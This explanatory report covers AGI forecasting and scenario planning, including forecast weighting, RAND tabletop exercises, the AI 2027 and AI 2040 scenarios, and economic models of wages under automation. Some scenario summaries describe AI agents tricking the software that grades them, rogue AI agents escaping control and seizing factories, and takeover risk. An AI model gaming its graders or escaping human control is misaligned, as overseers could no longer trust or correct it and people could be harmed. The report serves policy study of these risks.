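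A high correlation between the forecasts is plausible. FutureSearch found that every forecaster on its chart who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. In November, thezvi described the AI Futures update and Christiano's new predictions as two prominent reactions to the METR report, and worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

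The field is also small. Eli Lifland helps lead the Samotsvety forecasting group and co-wrote the AI Futures forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the best-known forecast based on computing power, now works at METR. RAND's review thanks her, Kokotajlo and Narayanan for their feedback. The move towards earlier dates is a weaker signal than the review suggests. The review argues that the signal is stronger because surveys, markets and models are independent methods, but the people behind them read the same news.

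It helps to sort forecasts by the evidence behind them and give each group one combined forecast. Forecasts from AI Futures, Christiano and everyone else who changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's report would form one group. The group's weight should depend on how much the planner trusts METR's evidence and the reasoning built on it, not on how many people have repeated the conclusion.

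### Allowing for a slowdown

The AI Futures forecast and Patel's summary of Christiano both assume that nobody slows down. Christiano himself thinks a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as fast as they could, but hopes the real probability is much lower because they won't.

Some slowing has begun. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. After training each new model, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on the next one. Amodei wants a law that makes every developer wait 60 to 90 days before a model can build its own successor without people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". In his September essay, he hopes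 for an extra year or two.

A planner can correct for a possible slowdown by averaging the forecasts with and without it, weighted by how likely it is. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 46% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and 66% by the end of 2030 if nobody slows down. A two-year slowdown would reduce the 2030 figure to 46%. If the planner thinks such a slowdown is 30% likely, the chance by the end of 2030 is 0.7 × 66% + 0.3 × 46% = 60%. The original forecast rises by about ten points a year, so a six-week delay would lower the chance by only about one point, and only if every leading company delayed.

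The planner should make this correction once, and only to forecasts that assume no slowdown. Metaculus's forecasters have presumably allowed for regulation already. The chance of a slowdown also isn't independent of the forecast, since evidence that AI is accelerating persuaded Amodei to call for one.

### Averaging the probabilities

The following example is illustrative. An early, a middle and a late view have each been through the corrections above, and two planners give them different weights:

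| | AGI by end of 2030 | AGI by end of 2035 | Weight, planner A | Weight, planner B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early view | 60% | 85% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Middle view | 20% | 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Late view | 8% | 20% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Planner A's average | 32% | 55% | | |
| Planner B's average | 22% | 42% | | |

Planner A's figure for 2030 is 0.4 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.3 × 8% = 32%, and the other figures use the same calculation. Averaging probabilities works better than averaging dates, because a forecast that includes some chance of AGI never arriving has no average date.

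The choice of weights matters more here than the choice of formula. With the geometric mean of odds, planner A would get 27% and 57%, and planner B would get 17% and 41%. These are all within about five points of the ordinary averages, while changing the weights moves the result by 10 to 13 points.

No formula sets the weights, but the three disagreements can guide them. A planner who finds METR's evidence convincing and thinks that benchmark skill mostly carries over to real work has a reason to choose weights like planner A's. One who thinks Naam's data are closer to the truth should choose weights nearer to planner B's. Keeping the separate forecasts beside the average is useful because someone who sees only "32%" can't tell whether the three forecasters agreed or were 52 points apart.

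### What the spread means for a planner

The two planners disagree about the weights but face nearly the same situation. Both put the probability of AGI by 2030 well above 10%, and both see a large chance (45% for A and 58% for B) that it won't have arrived by the end of 2035. A plan that fails if AGI arrives in 2029 is reckless under either set of weights, and so is a plan that spends everything by 2030 on the assumption that AGI will have arrived by then.

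For many decisions, the difference between 22% and 32% doesn't matter. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and is useful only if AGI arrives by 2030. At 32%, it is worth buying if it would prevent more than about $3.1 million of damage in that case. At 22%, the threshold is about $4.5 million. Planners using these two probabilities would disagree only about precautions that prevent an amount of damage between those figures, and both would buy one that prevents $20 million. 80,000 Hours makes the same point with an analogy. If 30% of experts expected an aeroplane to explode, nobody would board it because the experts hadn't reached a consensus.

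The weights should change as evidence comes in. Suppose the early view gives an 80% chance that by the end of 2027 some company will rely on AI alone to run its research, the middle view gives 30% and the late view 5%. With planner A's weights, the overall chance is about 43%. If a company does this by then, Bayes' rule raises the early view's weight from 0.4 to 0.75, and the chance of AGI by 2030 rises from 32% to 50%. If none does, the early view's weight falls to 0.14 and the chance of AGI by 2030 falls to 20%. Both calculations assume each view's forecast for 2030 stays the same.

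Weighted by how likely they are, those two results average back to 32%. A planner who expects next year's news to raise the estimate should therefore raise it now. A FutureSearch writer noticed this problem in April, after watching forecasters move their dates earlier, then later, then earlier again, and admitted to having a fairly good idea of which way the next change would go.

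## Building a "what if AGI?" scenario

A planner who has settled on a 32% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 still has to work out what to do if it arrives. To do that, the planner can suppose that AGI is already here and work out what happens next. The result is a scenario, an account of one possible future, not necessarily the most likely one, that people use to test plans. People whose forecasts differ by twenty years can work on a scenario together because nobody has to change their forecast.

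A "what if AGI?" scenario is useful without an agreed arrival date because many weaknesses in a plan don't depend on the year. If a hospital can't run for a week without its AI supplier, that is a problem whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2041. A planner who finds the weakness early also learns how long it takes to fix, and a repair that takes six years has to start well before anyone is sure of the date. Forecast probabilities still matter for deciding how much to spend on the repair now.

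### A procedure with an example

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites a literature review that found no standard method for building scenarios about new technology. The seven steps below cover what most approaches share. The example is an invented health ministry considering a ten-year contract with one AI supplier to run its hospitals' records, scheduling and billing.

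1. Name the decision. "Prepare for AGI" can't fail a test, but "sign the ten-year contract" can.
2. Fix what the AI can do, what it costs and who controls it. The ministry supposes that in 2030 one foreign company has a system that does all office work as well as good staff, for a tenth of their pay.
3. Choose the two or three uncertainties that matter most to the decision. The ministry picks whether other companies catch up within a year, and whether the supplier's government restricts exports.
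4. Write the events in order, with everyone doing what serves their own interests. The supplier offers a very low price, and the hospitals close their administrative departments. In 2032 its government cuts off foreign customers during a trade dispute.
5. Put a policy into the story. The ministry adds a clause that lets it change suppliers at 90 days' notice.
6. Record where the policy fails. No other company has a comparable system, and the clerks who could have run the hospitals by hand left two years ago, so the clause is worthless.
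7. Repeat the test in a contrasting scenario. If several companies catch up by 2031, the clause works well, and a reserve of trained clerks would be a waste of money.

The ministry still doesn't know which future is more likely, but it knows that the clause alone is not enough. It can look for measures that help in either future, such as keeping its records in a format that any supplier's system can read.

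### Changing only the date

One of the simplest sets of AGI scenarios comes from an economist writing for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, describes three:

- business as usual, in which AI automates some mental work and the people it displaces move into new jobs that are, on average, more productive;
- AGI in 20 years, in which AI gradually learns to do all human work by about 2043;
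- AGI in five years, in which the same thing happens by the end of 2028.

In the first scenario, there is no limit to how complex a task people can do, so they keep moving to harder work as machines take over the easier work. The other two scenarios assume that the human brain has such a limit and that AI reaches it.

Because the two AGI scenarios differ only in speed, comparing them makes it easy to see why a policy fails. A policy that works in the slower scenario but fails in the faster one is too slow, such as a tax reform that takes parliament eight years to pass. A policy that fails in both needs a different design.

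Korinek thought each of the three scenarios had more than a 10% chance, so he recommended that governments test their economic policies against all of them. He gave no more precise figures, so a government can't use his estimates to decide which scenario deserves the most money. He advised governments to have experts update the probabilities regularly, using AI test results, investment, adoption and, eventually, productivity and employment figures. He also favored policies that can start small, such as a modest basic income that a government could raise if AGI arrived.

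None of the three scenarios specifies who controls the AI, and the economic model behind them assumes an efficient economy. A government worried that one company might own the only AGI would have to add that possibility itself.

### Five futures from nine questions

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five futures, ranging from an AI winter, when progress and investment stall, to an intelligence explosion. Its two main variables are control and whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly. Each future has two endings.

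The think tank's team began with 25 factors and cut them to nine that were relevant to decisions and reasonably independent of each other. It turned each factor into a yes-or-no question with a written threshold. For example, the answer for automated AI research is "yes" if AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times as fast. Based on METR's central estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, the answer was still "no" in October 2026.

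Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers, too many to write up, so the team looked for pairs and triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Ruling out one pair removes 128 of the 512 combinations. The team then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten types.

Some of these exclusions are debatable. The team ruled out an AI arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research because it thought AI would not otherwise become a high enough security priority. But governments can start a race because of what they expect AI to do. The team also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, don't lead to large-scale misuse. Its stated reason is that these futures are less relevant to policy, not that they are unlikely. Readers who treat the five futures as a representative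 sample will therefore overestimate how dangerous open models are.

The "Plateau" future shows how a scenario can test a policy. AI companies run short of good training data, and their agents learn to trick the software that grades them. In 2027 the leading company gambles on a training run that uses five times the computing power of any earlier public model. In one ending the run disappoints, investors pull out, and people spend the next two years putting cheap, modest AI to good use. In the other it succeeds, and four months later a rival releases an open-weight model that is nearly as good, with protections against misuse. A group of researchers breaks those protections in December 2027, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

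In the second ending, governments respond by banning the open publication of large models. By then the dangerous copies are already online, and nobody can recall them. An earlier ban might have prevented the attacks, but in the first ending it would have deprived hospitals and small firms of useful tools for no benefit. So the ban's value depends on its timing and on the outcome of one training run. People could easily overlook this when arguing for or against open models in general.

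The plateau hasn't happened. In the story, progress has stalled by late 2026, but by then real models were beating most forecasts on benchmarks. The Centre for Future Generations also claims that there is no business-as-usual future, because widespread use of existing AI would be enough to change work and institutions. This contradicts Korinek less than it seems to, since people also lose their jobs and find others in his business-as-usual scenario.

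### Officials in a simulated crisis

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises give participants a crisis and two hours to respond. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and everything else stays as it is today. Ten to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, which must recommend a course of action to the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the second turn, the situation usually gets worse, and the players look back at their first decisions.

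RAND reasons that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the government to handle mainly through laws passed in advance, so policy will probably develop in response to crises. Girven describes the programme's first 52 runs and gives its goal as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now counts hundreds of runs.

In one scenario, a cyberattack hijacks vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread around the world, and are taking over factories. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on four runs with these players:

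| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

The players' choices in the first turn depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. The government couldn't do both, so the players wanted a faster way to trace such attacks and a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres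 that might be compromised.

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and in the third run nine of the 12 were junior analysts. The results are therefore better evidence of what informed people think of in two hours than of how a real cabinet would behave. The players' wish lists also don't show that the capabilities they asked for would work. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players may already have some of these capabilities, which would be a better test.

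In another scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company claims to have AGI and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found over six runs that players' advice depended on how long they thought the government had to act, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if that meant bypassing normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

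*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of results. In total, 119 participants took part in ten exercises about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. The participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This would also help against a natural pandemic, so it is worth considering even if one doubts that AGI is close.

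RAND has also run the exercises in Europe. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had groups of 15 to 20 senior officials play cabinet members in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, so government pressure on the first developer could no longer solve the problem.

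### Scenario scrutiny

RAND's players have to invent a response, but someone who already has a policy can test it by trying to write a believable story in which it succeeds. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* calls this "scenario scrutiny" and recommends asking at every step what happens next and whether anyone could do better for themselves by acting differently.

The group found a gap in its own plan by writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has an AI that codes better than any human. Each country would have a reason to continue in secret, and neither would want to stop unless it could check on the other. Much of the technology for checking didn't exist, so the group added an earlier crash programme to develop it, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. The group also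 changed its advice for the present, because the technology has to exist before the pause can begin.

They also tried out a law that would make AI companies liable for the harm their systems cause. In *AI 2027*, the leading company has to choose between using an AI it doesn't trust and losing its lead to a Chinese rival two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect that choice. But as the AI Futures Project accepts, liability could work well in a scenario where the main danger is criminals misusing AI, because courts could still make the company pay. Failing in one scenario is therefore not enough reason to reject a policy. Its supporters should describe a future in which it helps and argue that this future is likely.

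Succeeding in one scenario doesn't prove that a policy is good, either. The group compares the test to requiring a blueprint from every firm that bids for a building contract. A blueprint isn't enough to win the contract, but a firm that can't produce one shouldn't be considered.

One reader objected that governments often don't follow their interests, and gave American tariffs as an example. The group's rule lets writers have people act against their interests if the writers explain why. That is sensible, but a writer can find a reason for almost anything. A safer approach is to write the same crisis twice, once with leaders who calculate their interests and once with leaders who react to an insult.

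### What *AI 2040* adds

The story the group was writing, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, delaying its arrival from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, so that governments can see what is happening and dozens of companies around the world can catch up with the leaders. The two countries also set up "mutually assured compute destruction", named after the nuclear standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed itself.

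*AI 2027* was a forecast. The new scenario recommends a policy, called Plan A, and compares it with four other ways the United States could respond. It doesn't expect governments to adopt Plan A, but it does predict roughly what would happen if they did. Critics can therefore object that the plan is politically impossible or that the predicted effects are wrong, and it helps to keep these two objections separate.

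Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* objects on political grounds, comparing the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside politics, personal interest and greed. Scrutinizing a scenario is supposed to catch this sort of weakness. A recommendation may fairly ask leaders to behave better than they usually do, but a plan that depends on it is much less useful to an official who has to assume leaders will behave as usual.

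The plan's timing has also become a problem. The deal comes in 2029, a year before superintelligence would have arrived. By November 2026, several of the same authors expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down. On that forecast, the deal would come about two years too late. The authors had said that they wanted something like Plan A soon and had chosen 2029 only because a story needs dates, but a reader who forgets this caveat could conclude that there are three years left to negotiate.

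### How a detailed story misleads

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but less likely to happen. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have. Each step is likely, but the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A sixth step with the same odds would reduce it to about 26%.

Even professional forecasters can judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than one of the events in it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than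 one of them alone.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss an ending because one route to it is unlikely. The 33% is the chance of only one route. If companies could lose control of AI in a dozen ways, the chance that at least one of them happens may be high even though each is improbable.

Scenarios also reflect their writers' assumptions. The AI Futures Project admits that a story doesn't show which parts its writers are sure of, and says that perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario is becoming too attached to it. The group adds notes and supplements to its scenarios and writes several with different starting points. These measures help, but people who share an outlook may write five scenarios with the same blind spot. It is better to have someone who disagrees write one of them, because people who expect AGI in 2045, for example, would probably choose different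 uncertainties than the AI Futures Project does.

Donors can also influence which futures people study, even if they don't influence the findings. The RAND centre that runs the exercises takes gifts from several donors known for worrying about catastrophic risks from AI, including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, which may well be true.

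A frightening scenario can also be used to campaign. Semafor argues that the AI safety movement has used fear to motivate people, most clearly in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo replies that his group aims for careful analysis rather than persuasion. Whatever their aim, writers can't control how others use their scenario. AI companies can use it as advertising, because a product that might take over the world sounds impressive. A scenario's publishers can limit this by putting a probability on the first page and publishing a contrasting story beside it.

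### Whether scenarios improve decisions

Companies and governments have used scenarios for decades, but there is little evidence that they lead to better decisions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* calls empirical evidence of any effect on executives' judgement "almost nonexistent". Supporters mostly offer anecdotes, such as the article's account of how a scenario about a deregulated, global market persuaded managers at the delivery company UPS to buy a chain with more than 3,500 shops in 2001. Nobody knows whether they would have bought it anyway.

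*The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (2016), a study of four companies, found that people tended to rely more on intuition after taking part in scenario planning. The researchers didn't choose the participants at random, so something else may have caused the change. Relying more on intuition isn't necessarily an improvement, either. Intuition may help managers who have spent years in their industry, but nobody has experience of AGI to draw on.

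Involving decision-makers has a little more support. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, a review of research on scenarios in policy-making, concludes that results are more valid and credible when policy-makers help to develop the scenarios. It also lists the areas where researchers still need to gather evidence. For now, the best reason to use scenarios is that they sometimes expose a specific flaw that people can check for themselves, such as the lack of technology for verifying a pause.

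### Joining scenarios to forecasts

Scenarios cover a wide range of futures but usually come without probabilities, which forecasts provide, though generally for one narrow question at a time. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) proposes combining the two. Planners first write several scenarios, and forecasters then estimate the chances of nearer-term events that would show which scenario the world is heading towards.

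A question helps show which scenario is unfolding only if its answer would differ between the scenarios. The health ministry could ask whether at least three companies will offer AI systems of similar ability by the end of 2028. Suppose the chance is 80% if the world is heading for many suppliers and 10% if it is heading for one. The answer would then be strong evidence about which contract to sign. Whether AI companies will spend more next year is a poor question, because the answer is probably yes in both cases. Treasurers Roundtable's *Strategic Foresight* (2021) recommends using clusters of such questions as signposts, which is sensible because a single answer can easily mislead.

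*Integrated Strategic Forecasting* describes a five-step method that RAND and Metaculus developed from this idea. Planners list the forces that could shape the future and focus on those that are both important and uncertain. Forecasting the other forces can't improve a plan, because they are either already certain or irrelevant to the decision.

Combining forecasts with scenarios has limits for AGI. Forecasters have shown their accuracy mostly on questions that resolve within about a year, so they can tell a planner much more about where 2027 is heading than about the late 2030s. Forecasting questions also help planners distinguish only between scenarios that somebody has written down. A ministry that has prepared for AGI from one supplier or from many could watch all its signposts and still miss a third possibility, such as a government taking over the leading company.

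## Planning for work if machines can do most jobs

A labour ministry can test its plans the way the hypothetical health ministry tested its contract, by supposing that AI able to do most jobs goes on sale and working out what happens to employment and pay. In economists' models, the result depends heavily on whether any necessary work remains that only people can do. Pay can rise as the share of tasks automated goes from 50% to 90%, then collapse as it goes from 90% to 100%.

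### Where employment stands now

AI has not yet caused widespread job losses in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Employment at the firms in these records grew about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

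Young workers are the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Young employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Firms have mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissed more people. The decline is largest where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it as a helper.

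This evidence doesn't prove that AI caused the gap. Remote work is another possible explanation, because people can do many exposed jobs from home, and companies may avoid hiring beginners they can't train in person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap persisted when they controlled for remote work or rising interest rates, but shrank when they controlled for education. Part of the gap also opened before ChatGPT was released, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data.

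The timing also casts some doubt on the AI explanation. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. Yet only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, according to Employ America's *Don’t Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*, and even in July 2026 the share was only about 22%. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen over the past three years among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

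Comparisons between firms are more encouraging. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports on a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs. Entry-level headcount grew 12% at the firms that spent most on AI in the two years after they adopted it. This doesn't show that AI creates entry-level jobs, since a fast-growing firm may have more money for both software and staff. A ministry's scenario should therefore start from roughly normal employment, with a possible early problem in hiring beginners.

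### A worker with ten tasks

Economists who study automation often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the rest and can finish more work. If customers want the extra work, her time becomes more valuable.

Suppose an insurance claims handler earns $30 an hour. Each claim requires ten tasks that take her an hour each, and her employer charges $300 for it. AI then learns to do some of the tasks at a computing cost of $2 each:

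| Tasks AI can do | Her hours per claim | Computing cost per claim | Most she could earn an hour | Price per claim at which she still earns $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $0 | $30 | $300 |
| Five | 5 | $10 | $58 | $160 |
| Nine | 1 | $18 | $282 | $48 |
| All ten | 0 | $20 | $2 | None |

The $58 and $282 figures hold only if a claim still sells for $300 and she gets all the savings. With nine tasks automated, each handler can finish ten times as many claims. Unless customers want ten times as many, the price falls or some handlers lose their jobs. At $60 a claim she would earn $42 an hour, and at $40 she would earn $22.

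Once AI can do all ten tasks needed to process a claim, at $2 each, a claim costs $20 to process without a human worker, and competition pushes the price towards $20. An employer would then pay the worker at most $2 per task. Her pay could rise for years while AI can do only some of the tasks, then collapse when it learns the last one, so high pay is not evidence that a job is safe.

### A race between automation and investment

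Korinek and Suh (2024) apply the same idea to a whole economy in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They rank all tasks by complexity, meaning how much computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below some level of complexity and none above it, and that level rises exponentially. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one can't easily make up for doing less of another.

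Automation has two opposite effects on wages. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the work that only people can do, but it also pushes people out of automated tasks to compete for the remaining ones. Investment in more machines helps wages because it makes human work scarcer relative to capital. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and soon afterwards fall by about 85%, even though some tasks still require people.

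This is the model behind the scenarios Korinek proposed for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, with a fourth one added:

| Scenario | Tasks that machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise steadily |
| AGI in 20 years | All of them by year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | All of them by year 5 | Collapse after about three years |
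| Burst of automation | Many at first, then few | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Output grows about 2% a year under business as usual. In the two AGI scenarios, growth eventually reaches 18% a year, which doubles output roughly every four years. But workers' wages end at about 36% of their starting level, calculated from the values Korinek and Suh use.

The burst scenario shows that wages can collapse without AGI. With the same values, this happens if machines keep taking over more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, because investment can't keep up. Even under business as usual, wages peak after about ten years if a tenth of income goes to something in fixed supply, such as minerals.

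These figures are illustrations, since Korinek and Suh assume the speed of automation instead of predicting it, and their main model has only one kind of worker. In a version where workers have different skills, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while most workers' pay falls.

### Pay tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can eventually do any kind of work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it.

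Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If people alone did some of it, the fixed number of people would limit everything else, and automating that work would be worth almost any amount of computing. People alone may still do some supplementary work, but only because they do it too cheaply for it to be worth automating.

In either case, a worker can earn no more than the cost of the computing needed to replace her. Her most expensive task to automate sets that limit. If the claims handler's tenth task took $50 of computing instead of $2, she could do only that task and earn up to $50 an hour, more than before AI. Pay would then stop rising with the economy. If total wages stayed at $15 trillion while output grew from $30 trillion to $300 trillion, the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, would fall from 50% to 5%. In Restrepo's model, it eventually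 approaches zero.

He also argues that total wages can't end up lower than before AGI, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. He reasons that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. If they would earn more there, the economy wasn't using them efficiently.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no computing and depends entirely on human work. Korinek and Suh start from an economy in which machines already do 61% of tasks and workers earn more by using them. In their model, full automation lowers wages to what people would earn if machines did nothing. Even with that wage guaranteed, workers whose present pay depends on machines would earn less than they do now.

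Workers in an AGI-free zone would also need land, energy and tools, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if these are scarce, though he expects AGI to help expand their supply. Korinek and Suh's result is safer for planners to prepare for because it assumes an economy closer to today's.

### What forecasters expect if AI advances quickly

Economists expect much milder effects when someone asks them to suppose very capable AI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. In their "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, at no greater cost. The economists gave it a 14% chance. The median forecasts for 2050 were:

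| | 2025 | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid scenario | AI experts, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |

Some of the fall in participation would happen anyway as the population ages. Economists expect participation of 59.2% in 2050 even if AI progress is slow, so rapid progress accounts for about four points of the fall, or roughly 10 million people. They expect unemployment of only 6% in the rapid scenario, and the AI experts expect 8%. In 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years. Participation is the better measure because unemployment figures leave out people who have given up looking for work.

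The economists forecast 3.5% growth, far below the 18% in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. The reason the economists gave most often was slow adoption, and they also mentioned ageing, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. In the scenario they considered, AI surpasses people at most tasks but not all, so their forecasts are weak evidence about full automation.

The median forecasts also come with a lot of uncertainty. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario and found about a one-in-seven chance that participation would fall below 45% by 2050. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey, so the true range of opinion could be wider or narrower. Karger and colleagues also found that economists disagreed about long-run outcomes mainly because they differed on what capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differed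 on how fast AI would progress. Agreeing on a date for AGI would therefore not settle what happens to jobs.

### What could keep people employed

Physical work is safe until robots are both capable and plentiful. In the rapid scenario, economists expect skilled trades and industrial jobs to shrink over decades, from 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, while care and service jobs grow from 46% to 57%. A reasonable guess is that robots will take over much physical work ten to twenty years after AI masters office work, with warehouse work going sooner than repairs in old houses.

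People might always prefer a human to a machine in some jobs. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. Restrepo doubts that the preference is so firm, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. They probably wouldn't, but many people would still want a human priest or a live band. It is much less certain that there would be enough such jobs for everyone.

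Jobs that exist because the law holds a human responsible are protected only as long as the law stays in place. A country could require human judges forever, or its parliament could change the rule within a year. Such rules also protect fewer jobs than they seem to. If the law requires a doctor to sign every diagnosis but AI does the examinations, one doctor could sign for work that used to take a whole department.

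Expensive computing could protect jobs for a long time, but only where a machine needs about as much computation as a brain to do the work. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ calculations a second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one brain. By those estimates, the world's computers equal 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Computing capacity would have to double 15 to 22 times to match three billion workers, which would take 30 to 44 years if it doubled every two years, or 15 to 22 years if it doubled every year. AI already does some tasks with far less computation than a brain, so many jobs would lose this protection much sooner.

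### Which preparations still help

Retraining works as long as there are other jobs to move to. It suits the case where AI does five tasks, and also the burst scenario, if people train for work that machines will be slow to learn. Of the six policies in Karger and colleagues' survey, retraining had the most support among economists, at 72%. The version they considered pays up to $25,000 a year for two years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, economists expect retraining to add about 2.76 million people to the labour force if AI advances rapidly. But if wages collapse in three years, a two-year course could prepare someone for a job that is about to disappear. If all ten tasks are automated in every occupation, retraining helps only people who can get one of the jobs kept for humans.

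Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and the lower wage of their new job. It has some of the best evidence behind it. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 study of an American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. The study compared people on either side of an eligibility cut-off and found that the programme shortened unemployment by about four months, raised total earnings by over $18,000 per person, and paid for itself.

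Suppose wage insurance covers half of a worker's lost pay. A claims handler who moves from a job paying $30 an hour to one paying $20 receives an extra $5 an hour. If AI can do every task in every job and the going wage falls to $2, the insurance pays her $14 an hour on top of her wage, and it pays the same to everyone else who used to earn $30. The scheme would then be permanent income support, and a payroll tax couldn't fund it because payrolls would have shrunk.

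Shorter hours can spread the remaining work among more people when each hour has become more valuable. At $42 an hour, the claims handler can earn her old weekly pay of $1,200 in under 29 hours, which leaves work for someone else. At $2 an hour, a 40-hour week pays only $80, or $40 each if two people split it. In the ten-task case, shorter hours would help only people who want some work and have another source of income.

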